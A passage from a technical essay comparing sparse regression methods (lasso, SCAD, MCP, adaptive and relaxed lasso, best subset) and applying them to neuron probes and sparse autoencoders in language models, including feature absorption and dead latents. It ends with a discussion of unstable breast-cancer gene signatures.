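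So a probe's validation accuracy is evidence that it detects its target, but the number of neurons it selects is a poor estimate of how many matter. Tuning may partly explain why Gao and colleagues selected several times as many neurons in Gemma 3 4B as Cavus and colleagues, who fixed the penalty. One precaution would be to use the largest λ whose validation score is within sampling error of the best. Another, which Leng and colleagues suggest for the lasso, is to tune for prediction and then remove the small coefficients, since such tuning tends to add irrelevant variables rather than drop relevant ones.

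### Penalties that spare large coefficients

Several methods are designed to remove small coefficients while shrinking large ones less than the lasso does. The table shows their results for the earlier example of orthonormal variables with least-squares coefficients of 3, 1 and 0.4, using a threshold of λ = 0.5.

| Method | 3 becomes | 1 becomes | 0.4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
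| Adaptive lasso (γ = 1) | 2.83 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SCAD (a = 3.7) | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| MCP (a = 3) | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Relaxed lasso (φ = 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Best subset | 3 | 1 | 0 |

**Best-subset selection** minimises ½‖y − Xb‖² over all coefficient vectors with at most k non-zero entries. Su and colleagues prove that a version that penalises the number of non-zero coefficients is not subject to their trade-off. If there are fewer relevant variables than samples, its false discovery proportion approaches zero and it finds nearly all the relevant variables as their coefficients grow. But best-subset selection is slow to compute. There are about 186 billion ways to choose 8 variables from 100. A modern solver can avoid checking them all, but it typically needed an hour or more for problems of that size in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie,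 Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017). The lasso computed its whole path in about a hundredth of a second.

**SCAD and MCP** replace λ|b| with a penalty that flattens out. Fan and Li, in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, wanted an estimator that leaves large coefficients nearly unbiased, sets small ones to zero, and changes continuously with the data. The lasso fails the first requirement and best-subset selection the third. Their smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD) meets all three for orthonormal variables. At a coefficient of size t, its slope is

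- λ, if t is at most λ
- (aλ − t)/(a − 1), if t lies between λ and aλ
- 0, if t is above aλ

Fan and Li suggest *a* = 3.7 for the SCAD penalty. *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty* (Zhang, 2010) introduced the minimax concave penalty (MCP), which starts to flatten immediately. For a coefficient of absolute size *t*, its slope is λ − *t*/*a* up to *t* = *a*λ and zero beyond. A very large *a* gives the lasso, and as *a* approaches zero, MCP approaches best-subset selection.

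Zhang compared the three penalties on 300 samples of 200 variables, some of them correlated. Each relevant coefficient was half the standard deviation of the noise. The table shows how often each method selected exactly the right variables at its best λ.

| Relevant variables | Lasso | SCAD | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 92% | 98% |
| 20 | 44% | 70% | 97% |
| 40 | 1% | 45% | 83% |

Zhang's simulation also compared the best λ for selecting variables with the best λ for estimating their coefficients. With 20 relevant variables, the best λ for selection was 4.3 times the best λ for estimation with the lasso, but only 1.7 times with MCP.

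With both penalties, the objective can have several local minima, so two programs may select different variables from the same data. Zhang proves that MCP can recover the support without the irrepresentable condition, but his proof covers only the solution his algorithm reaches. It also requires every relevant coefficient to be large enough that the penalty does not shrink it.

**The adaptive lasso** keeps a single minimum by giving each variable its own fixed penalty. Zou, in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, starts from an initial estimate β̃, such as least squares or ridge regression, and minimises

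½‖y − Xb‖² + λ Σ |bⱼ| / |β̃ⱼ|^γ

where γ is positive. A variable with a small initial coefficient therefore faces a large penalty. In Zhao and Yu's three-variable example with true coefficients (2, 3, 0), the lasso can never exclude X₃. Suppose γ = 1 and the initial estimates of the first two coefficients are accurate. The inner product of X₃ with the residual is then λ × ⅔(½ + ⅓), or 0.56λ, and its threshold is λ/|β̃₃|. So the adaptive lasso leaves X₃ out as long as its initial estimate is below 1.8, which is a very loose requirement for a coefficient that is really zero.

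Zou proves that, for a fixed number of variables and a suitable λ, the adaptive lasso finds the support with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. In the limit, it also estimates the non-zero coefficients as precisely as if the analyst had known the support. Zou extends the result to logistic regression, so it applies to probes in principle. In one simulation that violated the irrepresentable condition, the lasso path included the right set in 51% to 55% of datasets, even as the sample grew and the noise fell. Under the same changes, the adaptive lasso with γ = 2 improved from 73% to 100%.

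With more neurons than samples, the adaptive lasso's initial estimate would probably come from ridge regression. If ten highly correlated neurons are near copies of each other, ridge splits a coefficient of 1 into about 0.1 for each. With γ = 1, each then has a penalty weight of about 10, while an unrelated neuron with a coefficient of 0.3 has a weight of only 3.3. So the adaptive lasso may drop the strongest signal in the layer because it is spread across so many neurons.

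**The relaxed lasso** separates selection from shrinkage. Meinshausen (2007) proposed it because cross-validation makes the ordinary lasso select many irrelevant variables. In Hastie and colleagues' simplified version, the coefficients are

φ × (lasso coefficients) + (1 − φ) × (least-squares coefficients on the selected variables)

With φ = 1 this is the lasso, and with φ = 0 it removes the shrinkage entirely. The analyst can then use a large λ to keep irrelevant variables out without biasing the predictions. In an example from *A Regularized Method for Selecting Nested Groups of Relevant Genes* (2008), 3 of 1,000 variables were relevant. The lasso tuned for prediction selected many others as well, but when a second fit on the selected variables was added, the same kind of tuning selected exactly the three relevant ones. *Prediction Suboptimality of the Lasso in Sparse Linear Regression*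 (2026) reports that a ridge-based correction to the lasso improved its predictions in all 1,000 simulated datasets for each design and penalty level, with greater gains at larger penalties.

However, as *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) points out, the relaxed lasso can only choose among the sets on the lasso path, so Su and colleagues' minimum applies to it in full. In the three-variable example, every set on the path that contains X₁ and X₂ also contains X₃, so refitting cannot find the right set.

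### Which method wins at which signal strength

Hastie and colleagues compared the lasso, the relaxed lasso, best-subset selection and forward stepwise selection, which adds one variable at a time. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the true signal divided by that of the noise) from 0.05 to 6. A ratio of 1 means a perfect model would explain half the variance in the outcome. They used separate validation data to choose each method's settings.

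The lasso predicted better than best-subset selection when the signal was weak, and worse when it was strong. In one set of simulations with mild correlation, best-subset selection began to predict better at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.22 with 100 samples and 10 variables, and at about 0.42 with 500 samples and 100 variables. With 1,000 variables and at most 100 samples, it often did not beat the lasso at any ratio, though the three-minute limit on each search may have hurt its results. Forward stepwise selection performed much like best-subset selection throughout. The relaxed lasso did as well as or better than the other methods in nearly every case. Except at low ratios, it selected about as few variables as best-subset selection, while the ordinary lasso consistently selected many more.

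An earlier study had found best-subset selection clearly superior, but it used signal-to-noise ratios between about 2 and 10. Hastie and colleagues consider these unrealistic for noisy observational data, where they think explaining 20% of the variance may be typical. Zou's simulations show the same pattern. With 20 samples and a strong signal, the median prediction error relative to the noise was 0.41 for the lasso, 0.26 for the adaptive lasso and 0.22 for SCAD. With a weak signal, the lasso had the lowest error at 0.28, compared with 0.34 for the adaptive lasso and 0.43 for SCAD.

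All these figures measure prediction, and Hastie and colleagues warn that scoring the methods on support recovery might give different results. *High-dimensional regression in practice* (Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) scored selection in 2,394 scenarios with more variables than samples, some with real gene-expression data. No method was best in every scenario. SCAD went from best to worst as the problems became harder. The adaptive lasso was good at finding many relevant variables when correlations were weak, and the elastic net was good at this when they were strong. Stability selection was best at keeping false positives low. The lasso was usually a reasonable compromise.

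*A Discussion on Practical Considerations with Sparse Regression Methodologies* (2020) reran a test with medium noise and high correlation, and found that the relaxed lasso did better than MCP. Methods that limit the number of variables directly had fewer false discoveries but were less accurate. But *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) notes that best-subset selection tends to pick spurious variables when the signal is weak.

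Hallucination probes cover most of this range of signal strengths. If the two classes are the same size and a probe's scores for each are normally distributed with equal variance, we can calculate from its AUROC how much of the label's variance the scores explain. Cavus and colleagues' AUROCs for Gemma on three question sets, 0.628, 0.811 and 0.974, would correspond to about 5%, 28% and 65% of the variance, or signal-to-noise ratios of 0.05, 0.4 and 1.9. Replacing the lasso with SCAD or best-subset selection would be risky on the first two sets. On the third, the biomedical questions, the signal is strong enough that a penalty with less shrinkage might select neurons better, but there are far more neurons than samples, and all eight selected neurons had strongly correlated partners.

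## Sparse autoencoders as lasso problems

A sparse autoencoder selects latents to reconstruct an activation, much as a probe selects units to predict a label. Once training has fixed the dictionary, selecting the latents is also a lasso problem, and correlation and shrinkage cause the same kinds of error. The overlap between variables is easier to calculate here because the variables are the decoder directions. But training also chooses those directions, and the penalty can make it choose the wrong ones.

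### Coding one activation

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe the standard design, in which every decoder direction has length one and no activation is negative. Coding an activation vector x with a fixed dictionary D is then the same lasso as before, with one added constraint:

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ Σ hⱼ, with every hⱼ ≥ 0

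The directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Ruling out negative activations makes the irrepresentable condition one-sided. An active latent's direction still has an inner product of exactly λ with the residual. An inactive latent's inner product cannot exceed λ, but it can be any negative number, because only a negative activation could exploit it. Let D_A hold the directions of the truly active latents, and let 1 be a vector of ones. The derivation for the ordinary lasso then gives, for the direction dⱼ of every inactive latent,

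dⱼᵀ D_A (D_Aᵀ D_A)⁻¹ 1 < 1

As before, the left-hand side is a sum of regression coefficients, but now the condition fails only when the sum is large and positive. If an inactive direction has a cosine of −0.5 with each of three perpendicular active directions, the sum is −1.5. This direction passes here but would fail in an ordinary lasso, which could give it a negative coefficient. *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (2012) notes that the non-negative lasso cannot recover the support without this condition.

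### What one pass of the encoder misses

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If all the directions were perpendicular, the encoder could solve the lasso by taking the inner product of x with each direction, subtracting λ and applying ReLU. This is soft-thresholding for non-negative coefficients.

When directions overlap, a single encoder pass can give a different answer from the lasso. Suppose two perpendicular directions are active with strength 1, an inactive direction has a cosine of 0.4 with both, and λ = 0.1. The lasso gives the active latents 0.9 each. The inactive direction then has an inner product of 0.08 with the residual, which is below λ, so its latent stays at zero. A single pass uses the inner product with the whole activation instead, which is 0.8, and subtracting λ leaves the inactive latent at 0.7. Raising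 the threshold to 0.8 would remove it, but would also remove any real feature weaker than 0.8. A trained encoder can learn weights that cancel some of the interference, but it has to use the same weights on every input.

*On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) proves that one ReLU pass approximately recovers a sparse non-negative code if the directions have length one and are nearly perpendicular. Recovery improves as the code becomes sparser. The proof assumes the entries of the code are independent, which is unrealistic for text, where many features occur together.

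To test how much the single pass hurts performance, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with an iterative algorithm that solves the lasso separately for each input. On synthetic data, the algorithm recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, even in combinations that were absent from training. With the autoencoder's own dictionary, it did not match this result, because many of the learned directions were badly wrong. Solving for each input still performed better in their tests on real models. With a dictionary learned for this method, it gave better sparse probes than TopK autoencoders (which keep only the k largest activations) on all eight datasets for Gemma 2 2B.

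So the encoder is a weakness, but a better encoder cannot rescue a bad dictionary.

### How many active latents coherence can guarantee

The earlier guarantee based on the largest correlation applies directly to a dictionary, with coherence μ in place of the largest correlation. It covers any set of k active latents if k is below (1 + 1/μ)/2. Requiring activations to be non-negative doesn't raise this limit, because the worst case already has only positive coefficients.

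A dictionary with more directions than coordinates cannot have zero coherence. Take m unit vectors in d dimensions and add up the squared inner products of all ordered pairs, including each vector with itself. The total is always at least m²/d. The m self-pairs contribute 1 each, and the other m(m − 1) pairs contribute at most μ² each, so

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this lower bound is 0.0151, so the guarantee covers at most 33 active latents even for a perfectly spread dictionary. Random directions are much less evenly spread. By a standard approximation, the largest cosine between any two would be about 0.097, which lowers the limit to 5 active latents.

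Trained dictionaries do even worse. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 coordinates. Their dictionaries had coherences from 0.585 to 1.000. When coherence is a third or more, the guarantee covers only a single active latent.

Researchers use far more active latents than that. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report in *Sparse but Wrong* that publicly available autoencoders very often have fewer than 100 active latents per token, and that about 200 worked best in their own tests.

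Those codes may still be right, because the guarantee is sufficient but not necessary. It has to cover the worst case, in which the active directions all lean away from one another and towards the same inactive direction. For a typical set of latents in a random dictionary, Wainwright's formula with 4,096 samples and 65,536 variables allows about 176 active latents when there is little noise, compared with the 5 that coherence guarantees. *Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by L1 minimization* (2011) describes a similar result for a given matrix. If the matrix's coherence is at most of order 1/log p, where p is the number of variables, the lasso recovers most sufficiently sparse vectors. *Perfect Recovery Conditions For Non-Negative Sparse Modeling* (2015) also notes that the non-negative lasso succeeds on many observations that fail the paper's sufficient condition.

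The typical case may still be too optimistic for a language model, because features in text do not combine at random. If related features tend to occur together and their directions also overlap, the sets of features that matter most in practice may be among the hardest to recover.

### Must an overcomplete dictionary violate the condition?

Chaudhry and colleagues make the stronger claim that overcomplete dictionaries for language models, meaning those with more latents than coordinates, necessarily violate the irrepresentable condition. But overcompleteness alone does not imply a violation. The evenly spread dictionary above has 16 times as many directions as coordinates and satisfies the condition for every set of up to 33 latents.

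One of their own synthetic dictionaries, with 1,024 independent random directions in 256 dimensions and 16 active at a time, is also a counterexample. An inactive latent's value in the condition varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.26, so a value above 1 is nearly four standard deviations from zero. Even with 1,008 inactive latents that could exceed 1, the one-sided condition should hold for more than 90% of sets of 16.

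Still, every overcomplete dictionary violates the condition for *some* set of latents. *On the sign recovery by LASSO, thresholded LASSO and thresholded Basis Pursuit* (2018) proves that a code satisfying the condition has a smaller sum of absolute values than any other code for the same vector. With more directions than coordinates, some weighted sum of the directions is zero. Moving its negative terms to the other side gives two non-negative codes for the same vector, with no latent in common. They cannot both have the smaller sum, so at least one violates the condition. But these codes may need far more latents than any real activation does.

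The irrepresentable condition can hold even when coherence is high. It can hold when an inactive latent is a near copy of one active latent, or when all the directions have the same positive cosine with one another. But the margin can be tiny. With cosines of 0.9 and 16 active latents, the value that must stay below 1 is 0.993, which leaves almost no room for noise or small differences between the cosines.

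Learned dictionaries may well violate the condition often, and the absorbed directions described below are one reason to expect this. But Chaudhry and colleagues support their claim by measuring coherence, not the condition itself. Researchers could check whether the condition holds for the sets of latents that a trained autoencoder activates, but they would have to treat those sets as the true ones.

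### Shrinkage and its repairs

An L1 penalty shrinks a latent's activation just as it shrinks a lasso coefficient, so the autoencoder underestimates how strongly each feature is present. Chaudhry and colleagues found that an L1 autoencoder for Pythia 70M, with about 22 active latents, lost up to a quarter of the activations' magnitude. Three designs from 2024 address this, and each closely resembles a statistical method.

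| Design | How it avoids shrinkage | Statistical relative |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | One part of the encoder selects latents and another estimates their activations | Relaxed lasso |
| JumpReLU | Sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged | Hard thresholding; best-subset selection with a penalty on the number of variables |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest values and has no sparsity penalty | Best-subset selection with k variables |

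The last two matches are exact when the directions are orthonormal. If the inner products are 3, 1 and 0.4, JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 and TopK with k = 2 both return 3, 1 and 0, as best-subset selection would.

When directions overlap, the correspondences between sparse autoencoder activation functions and variable selection methods are only analogies. For example, best-subset selection compares how well whole sets of variables jointly fit the outcome. TopK scores each latent separately and keeps the k highest scores, so two nearly identical latents can take up two of the k places. TopK is therefore closer to ranking variables by their individual correlations with the outcome.

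A later version of JumpReLU, developed at Anthropic, resembles SCAD and MCP instead. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it, the penalty on a latent is the hyperbolic tangent of a multiple of its activation. The penalty rises almost linearly near zero, like the lasso's, and then flattens out, so it hardly shrinks strong activations.

The designs also differ in the shape of the region where a latent can be active. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that each latent of a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest latents, so whether one is active depends on the others, which allows more complicated regions. But k is the same for every input, however many features the input contains. In statistics, *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* ranks the variables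 and estimates how many to keep by finding the last one that improves the fit by more than noise plausibly would. A similar rule could choose k separately for each activation, though it would need an estimate of the noise.

### The adaptive elastic net autoencoder

Chaudhry and colleagues were mainly concerned with another problem, dead latents, which stop activating during training. They argue that when directions overlap strongly, a tiny change in x can produce a very different lasso code. A one-layer encoder cannot follow such jumps, so some of its latents go permanently silent. Their remedy combines the elastic net with the adaptive lasso:

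½‖x − Dh‖² + λ₁ Σ wⱼhⱼ + λ₂‖h‖²

The ridge term makes the ideal code change smoothly. Moving x by some distance provably moves the code by at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times that distance. The weight wⱼ depends on how latent j's average activation over recent text compares with a reference average, which is the average for the most active 5% of latents. In the Llama experiment, the weight is the square root of the reference average divided by the latent's own, with limits of 0.01 and 10.

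These weights differ from the adaptive lasso's because each latent has the same weight on every input. The adaptive lasso would instead set the weights using an initial estimate of the code for each input. Here, a latent whose average activation is a hundredth of the reference has ten times the base penalty, even on a text where its feature is strongly present.

Chaudhry and colleagues also prove that their method recovers the support without the irrepresentable condition, but their support is the set of all latents that are active anywhere in the data. In the theorem's limit, the L1 penalty on these latents vanishes, and each code becomes the solution to a non-negative ridge regression on the whole set, so it can have many non-zero entries. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the method finds the latents that are active in a particular activation.

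They first tested the method on synthetic data with known directions. When the directions were independent, all the designs worked reasonably well. The adaptive autoencoder had no dead latents but rebuilt the data slightly less accurately. They then gave all the directions a shared component, which raised the typical cosine between them to about 0.9. The table shows those results and the results for two language models. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

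| Data | Active latents, about | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, adaptive | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, high coherence | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Synthetic, high coherence | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Pythia 70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
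| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The adaptive design clearly performed best on the highly coherent synthetic data. Without the ridge term, an adaptive lasso usually collapsed to fewer than two active latents on that data, much as the classical theory would suggest. On the language models, the adaptive autoencoder usually had fewer dead latents but always reconstructed its input less accurately. With about 32 active latents on Llama, it explained 20% of the variance, compared with 51% for TopK.

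The comparison also puts TopK at a disadvantage because Chaudhry and colleagues left out the extra loss term that normally revives its dead latents during training. They did this to keep compute equal and to test the designs without such aids. They attribute the more even use of latents to heavier penalties on highly active ones, but their formula gives those latents lighter penalties. They also count a higher 90th percentile of coherence as better on Pythia, where their design scores higher, but a lower one as better on Llama, where it scores lower.

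Having fewer dead latents also does not mean that the remaining latents represent real features. Chaudhry and colleagues leave a full assessment of interpretability to future work.

### Absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an error that can occur when one feature implies another, even if the true directions are all perpendicular. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder can build the "starts with S" direction into its latent for "short" and leave the general "starts with S" latent off for that word.

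The L1 penalty favors merging a specific feature with the general feature it occurs with. Suppose the two features have perpendicular unit directions and each is present with strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent with a unit direction halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the specific feature never occurs without the general one, the autoencoder can give up the specific feature's own direction without reconstructing anything less accurately. If the specific feature sometimes occurred alone, the merged direction would reconstruct it badly, because removing the general part would require a negative activation of the general latent, and activations can't be negative.

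The irrepresentable condition gives the same number. If the dictionary contained both separate directions and the merged one, the merged direction's value would be 1/√2 + 1/√2 ≈ 1.41, which is above 1, so the lasso would choose the merged latent whenever both features were present. Removing shrinkage doesn't fix this. Replacing the two separate latents with the merged one lowers a penalty on the number of active latents from 2 to 1, a larger reduction than with L1, and frees one of the k places in a TopK autoencoder.

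Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four perpendicular features and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned all four. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 learned the sum of the two directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

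They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B. In one autoencoder, latent 6510 detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where latent 1085 was active instead. Latent 1085's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with that of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it supplied a similar amount of the first-letter direction. Zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Zeroing it had no significant effect when they first removed the probe's direction from it.

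That experiment is good evidence that the model uses the absorbed information. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that its feature is absent, which matters to anyone monitoring a model. For example, a latent for deception could be inactive on the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

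### The wrong number of active latents

If an analyst allows too few active latents in order to reach the range that coherence guarantees cover, the autoencoder can learn different directions as well as leave out relevant ones. In a lasso, the variables are fixed, so choosing too few only leaves out some relevant ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this with five perpendicular features, of which two were present on average. An autoencoder with an average of 2 active latents learned the features exactly. They started another autoencoder at the correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active latents, and training moved it away from that solution. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each picked up a positive component of it. When they made the correlations negative, the latents picked up a negative component instead.

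They explain why with a smaller case. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both features occur in 40% and neither occurs in the rest, and only one latent can be active at a time. With the two correct directions, the expected squared error is 0.4, because one feature is missing whenever both are present. Tilting the first latent towards feature 2, so that it mixes features 1 and 2 in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, lowers the error to 0.154. The error falls to zero if the autoencoder keeps feature 1 as one direction and uses an equal mixture of both features as the other, which is again absorption, but without an L1 penalty.

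A larger simulation had 50 features, with 11 present on average. With only 5 active latents, every latent was distorted, but the trained autoencoder's squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers often compare designs by how well they reconstruct at a given sparsity, which here would lead them to choose the distorted dictionary over the correct one. With 18 active latents, some directions were wrong but many were correct.

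Starting training with 20 active latents and reducing the number to 11 gave the correct features, while starting with 2 and increasing the number left many features wrong. So if the right number is unknown, it seems safer to start too high.

For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. Mixing makes latents share components, which raises this average. In the simulations, it was lowest at the true number of active latents. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when the number of active latents fell below about 200, and sparse probes built from the latents also worked best at around 200. The coherence guarantee covers only up to 25 active latents for a dictionary of the size they used for Gemma (32,768 directions in 2,304 dimensions), even if the directions are evenly spread.

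The best number of active latents is not always 200. In one layer of Gemma, the average stayed nearly flat over a wide range, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the average more to rule out numbers that are too low than to find the best one. The best number also depends on the size of the dictionary. When they gave an autoencoder only 25 latents for the 50 features, it fell from 11 to about 7.6. Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at 25 to 50 active latents in Gemma's earlier layers and 50 to 100 in its later ones. But the results varied by letter, so they warn against treating these ranges as optimal, and a single setting may be too low for some latents and too high for others.

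### Merging and splitting in the objective itself

More data or better optimisation would not necessarily prevent these errors. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analyses the objective at the population level, as if the autoencoder had unlimited data. In its model, each feature adds a positive multiple of one direction. The objective alone can cause both merging, where one latent combines several features, and splitting, where several latents share one feature. Absorption happens in sequence, as latents selected earlier change what is left for later ones to explain. The same process can lead different training runs to different dictionaries.

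Tang and colleagues prove a more favourable result, that under certain conditions the global minima of a broad class of such objectives recover the features correctly. The two papers need not conflict, because this result holds only under those conditions. In the example with "short", the absorbed dictionary has a lower loss than the true one, so any guarantee that the minimum is correct has to exclude cases where one feature implies another in this way. Such pairs are common in language, since a word determines its first letter and a city determines its country.

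The ICML paper also separates recovering a feature's direction from recovering its activation pattern, and finds that neither implies the other in general. For example, when absorption occurred in the four-feature simulation, the latent for feature 0 had exactly the right direction but did not activate whenever feature 1 was present. Comparing its direction with the true one would have given it a perfect score.

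## Unstable gene lists in cancer research

Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder can produce different dictionaries, and two sparse probes for the same label can select different neurons. Cancer researchers ran into the same problem in the early 2000s, when they began looking for genes whose activity in a tumour predicts whether the cancer will spread. Their gene lists hardly overlapped, although the predictions were often good.

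### Two signatures with three genes in common

A gene signature is a short list of genes with a rule that turns their activity, or expression, into a prediction. In 2002 a group in Amsterdam published a signature of 70 genes for early breast cancer, selected using 78 patients. In 2005 a group in Rotterdam published one of 76 genes, selected using 115 patients. Both predicted metastasis in patients outside the training data, but only three genes were on both lists.

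Some of this mismatch arose because the two groups used different microarrays (chips that measure thousands of genes at once) and their patients differed. Only 38 of the 76 Rotterdam genes were on the Amsterdam chip.

*Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) removed these differences by reanalysing the Amsterdam data with the Amsterdam group's own method, which ranks genes by their correlation with the outcome and keeps the top 70. Unlike the lasso, this method scores each gene separately, so a gene's near copies do not affect its score.

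The researchers had data on 5,852 genes from 96 patients. They built a classifier from each successive group of 70 genes down the ranking, and seven of the lower groups predicted as well as the top one. The lowest contained the genes ranked 701 to 770. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 random divisions of the patients into 77 for training and 19 for testing. In more than 70% of the divisions, at least one lower group made no more errors than the top 70 on either the training or the test set. Ties are easy to get with only 19 test patients, so this doesn't prove that the groups are exactly equal, but the data gave little reason to prefer the top 70.

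The top 70 genes also depended on which patients were sampled. Any two sets of 77 patients drawn from 96 share at least 58 patients, yet their lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When Ein-Dor and colleagues drew patients with replacement, to imitate separate groups of patients more closely, the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes. Two random lists would share about 0.8 genes, so the ranking reflects a real signal. But an overlap of 12.2 genes is a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.10, compared with 0.47 for the hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected on resampled trivia questions.

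### Why a stable list needs thousands of patients

Ein-Dor and colleagues traced the instability to three properties of the data. Many genes correlate with survival (1,234 at a false discovery rate of 10%). Their correlations with survival differ only slightly. Each measured correlation also varies a lot from one group of patients to another. For groups of 77 patients, the standard deviation is about 0.1, while the correlations of the leading genes are only 0.3 to 0.5.

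Suppose two genes have true correlations of 0.40 and 0.35 with survival, and the errors in estimating the two correlations are independent. With 77 patients, the weaker gene will rank above the stronger one about 36% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 1,600 patients. For a gene near the cut-off for the top 70, hundreds of other genes have correlations this close to its own.

Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, turned this reasoning into a general calculation. They treated each measured correlation as a true value plus random error, then calculated how much two lists of top genes should overlap for a given number of patients. For breast cancer, a typical overlap of 50% would require several thousand patients.

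Later work with more data supports this. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight datasets from the same type of chip to get 1,372 samples. With 600 samples per list, the average overlap was only 16.56%. The overlap is far lower at the sample sizes of the early studies. Drier and Domany (2011), in *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same...*, put it at 2–3% when about 100 patients are used to pick about 100 genes from 10,000, compared with 1% by chance.

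Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, found that the predictions could be fragile as well. They reanalysed seven large published cancer studies, drawing many random training sets from each instead of using only the original one. The selected genes depended strongly on the training set, and in five of the seven studies the predictions were no better than chance. Each published success rate came from one of a vast number of possible splits into training and test patients, and Drier and Domany note that many of these rates were improbably good compared with those from other splits. In some cases, information about the test patients had leaked into the training.

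### Random genes also predict survival

If genes ranked 701 to 770 predict well, genes chosen at random might too. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) compared 47 published signatures with random ones, drawing 1,000 random sets of the same size for each. It confirmed that 42 of the 47 were associated with survival. But 11 of the 47 had a weaker association than the median random set, and only 18 had a stronger one than the best 5% of random sets.

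Gene signatures from unrelated research also passed the usual significance test. They came from studies of laughter after meals, the location of skin cells in the body, and mice that had lost fights.

Venet and colleagues propose cell proliferation as the explanation. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and more than half of the measured genes correlate with how fast the tumour's cells divide. To test this explanation, they found the genes whose activity in normal tissue most closely follows a known marker of cell division, then adjusted the tumour data for the average activity of those genes. Almost all associations with survival disappeared, for both published and random signatures. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature did not remove the influence of proliferation, because so many other genes also correlate with it.

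Averaging many genes can reveal a signal that is weak in each one. If every gene correlates at only 0.2 with proliferation and the rest of its variation is independent noise, the average of 10 genes correlates with proliferation at 0.54, and the average of 100 at 0.90. A random set of 100 genes is therefore nearly as good a measure of proliferation as a carefully chosen set, while a small random set is noticeably worse.

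*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* (2013) raises several objections to the work of Venet and colleagues. The three unrelated signatures had fairly modest hazard ratios, from 1.8 to 2.4. Venet and colleagues accepted an association in either direction, whereas a biological hypothesis normally predicts one. They also tested the unrelated signatures on only one group of patients, and a chance association should fail in others. These are good reasons to demand more than a low p-value from a new signature, but they are less convincing as a rebuttal, since a signal shared by half the genes would be present in other patients too.

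The Rotterdam group had tried random sets of 76 genes and found them little better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.515 compared with 0.694 for its own signature. Random genes do not succeed under every procedure, so a comparison must train and test the random sets in the same way as the chosen set. The same applies to comparisons with random neurons.

### Thirty-two ways of selecting genes

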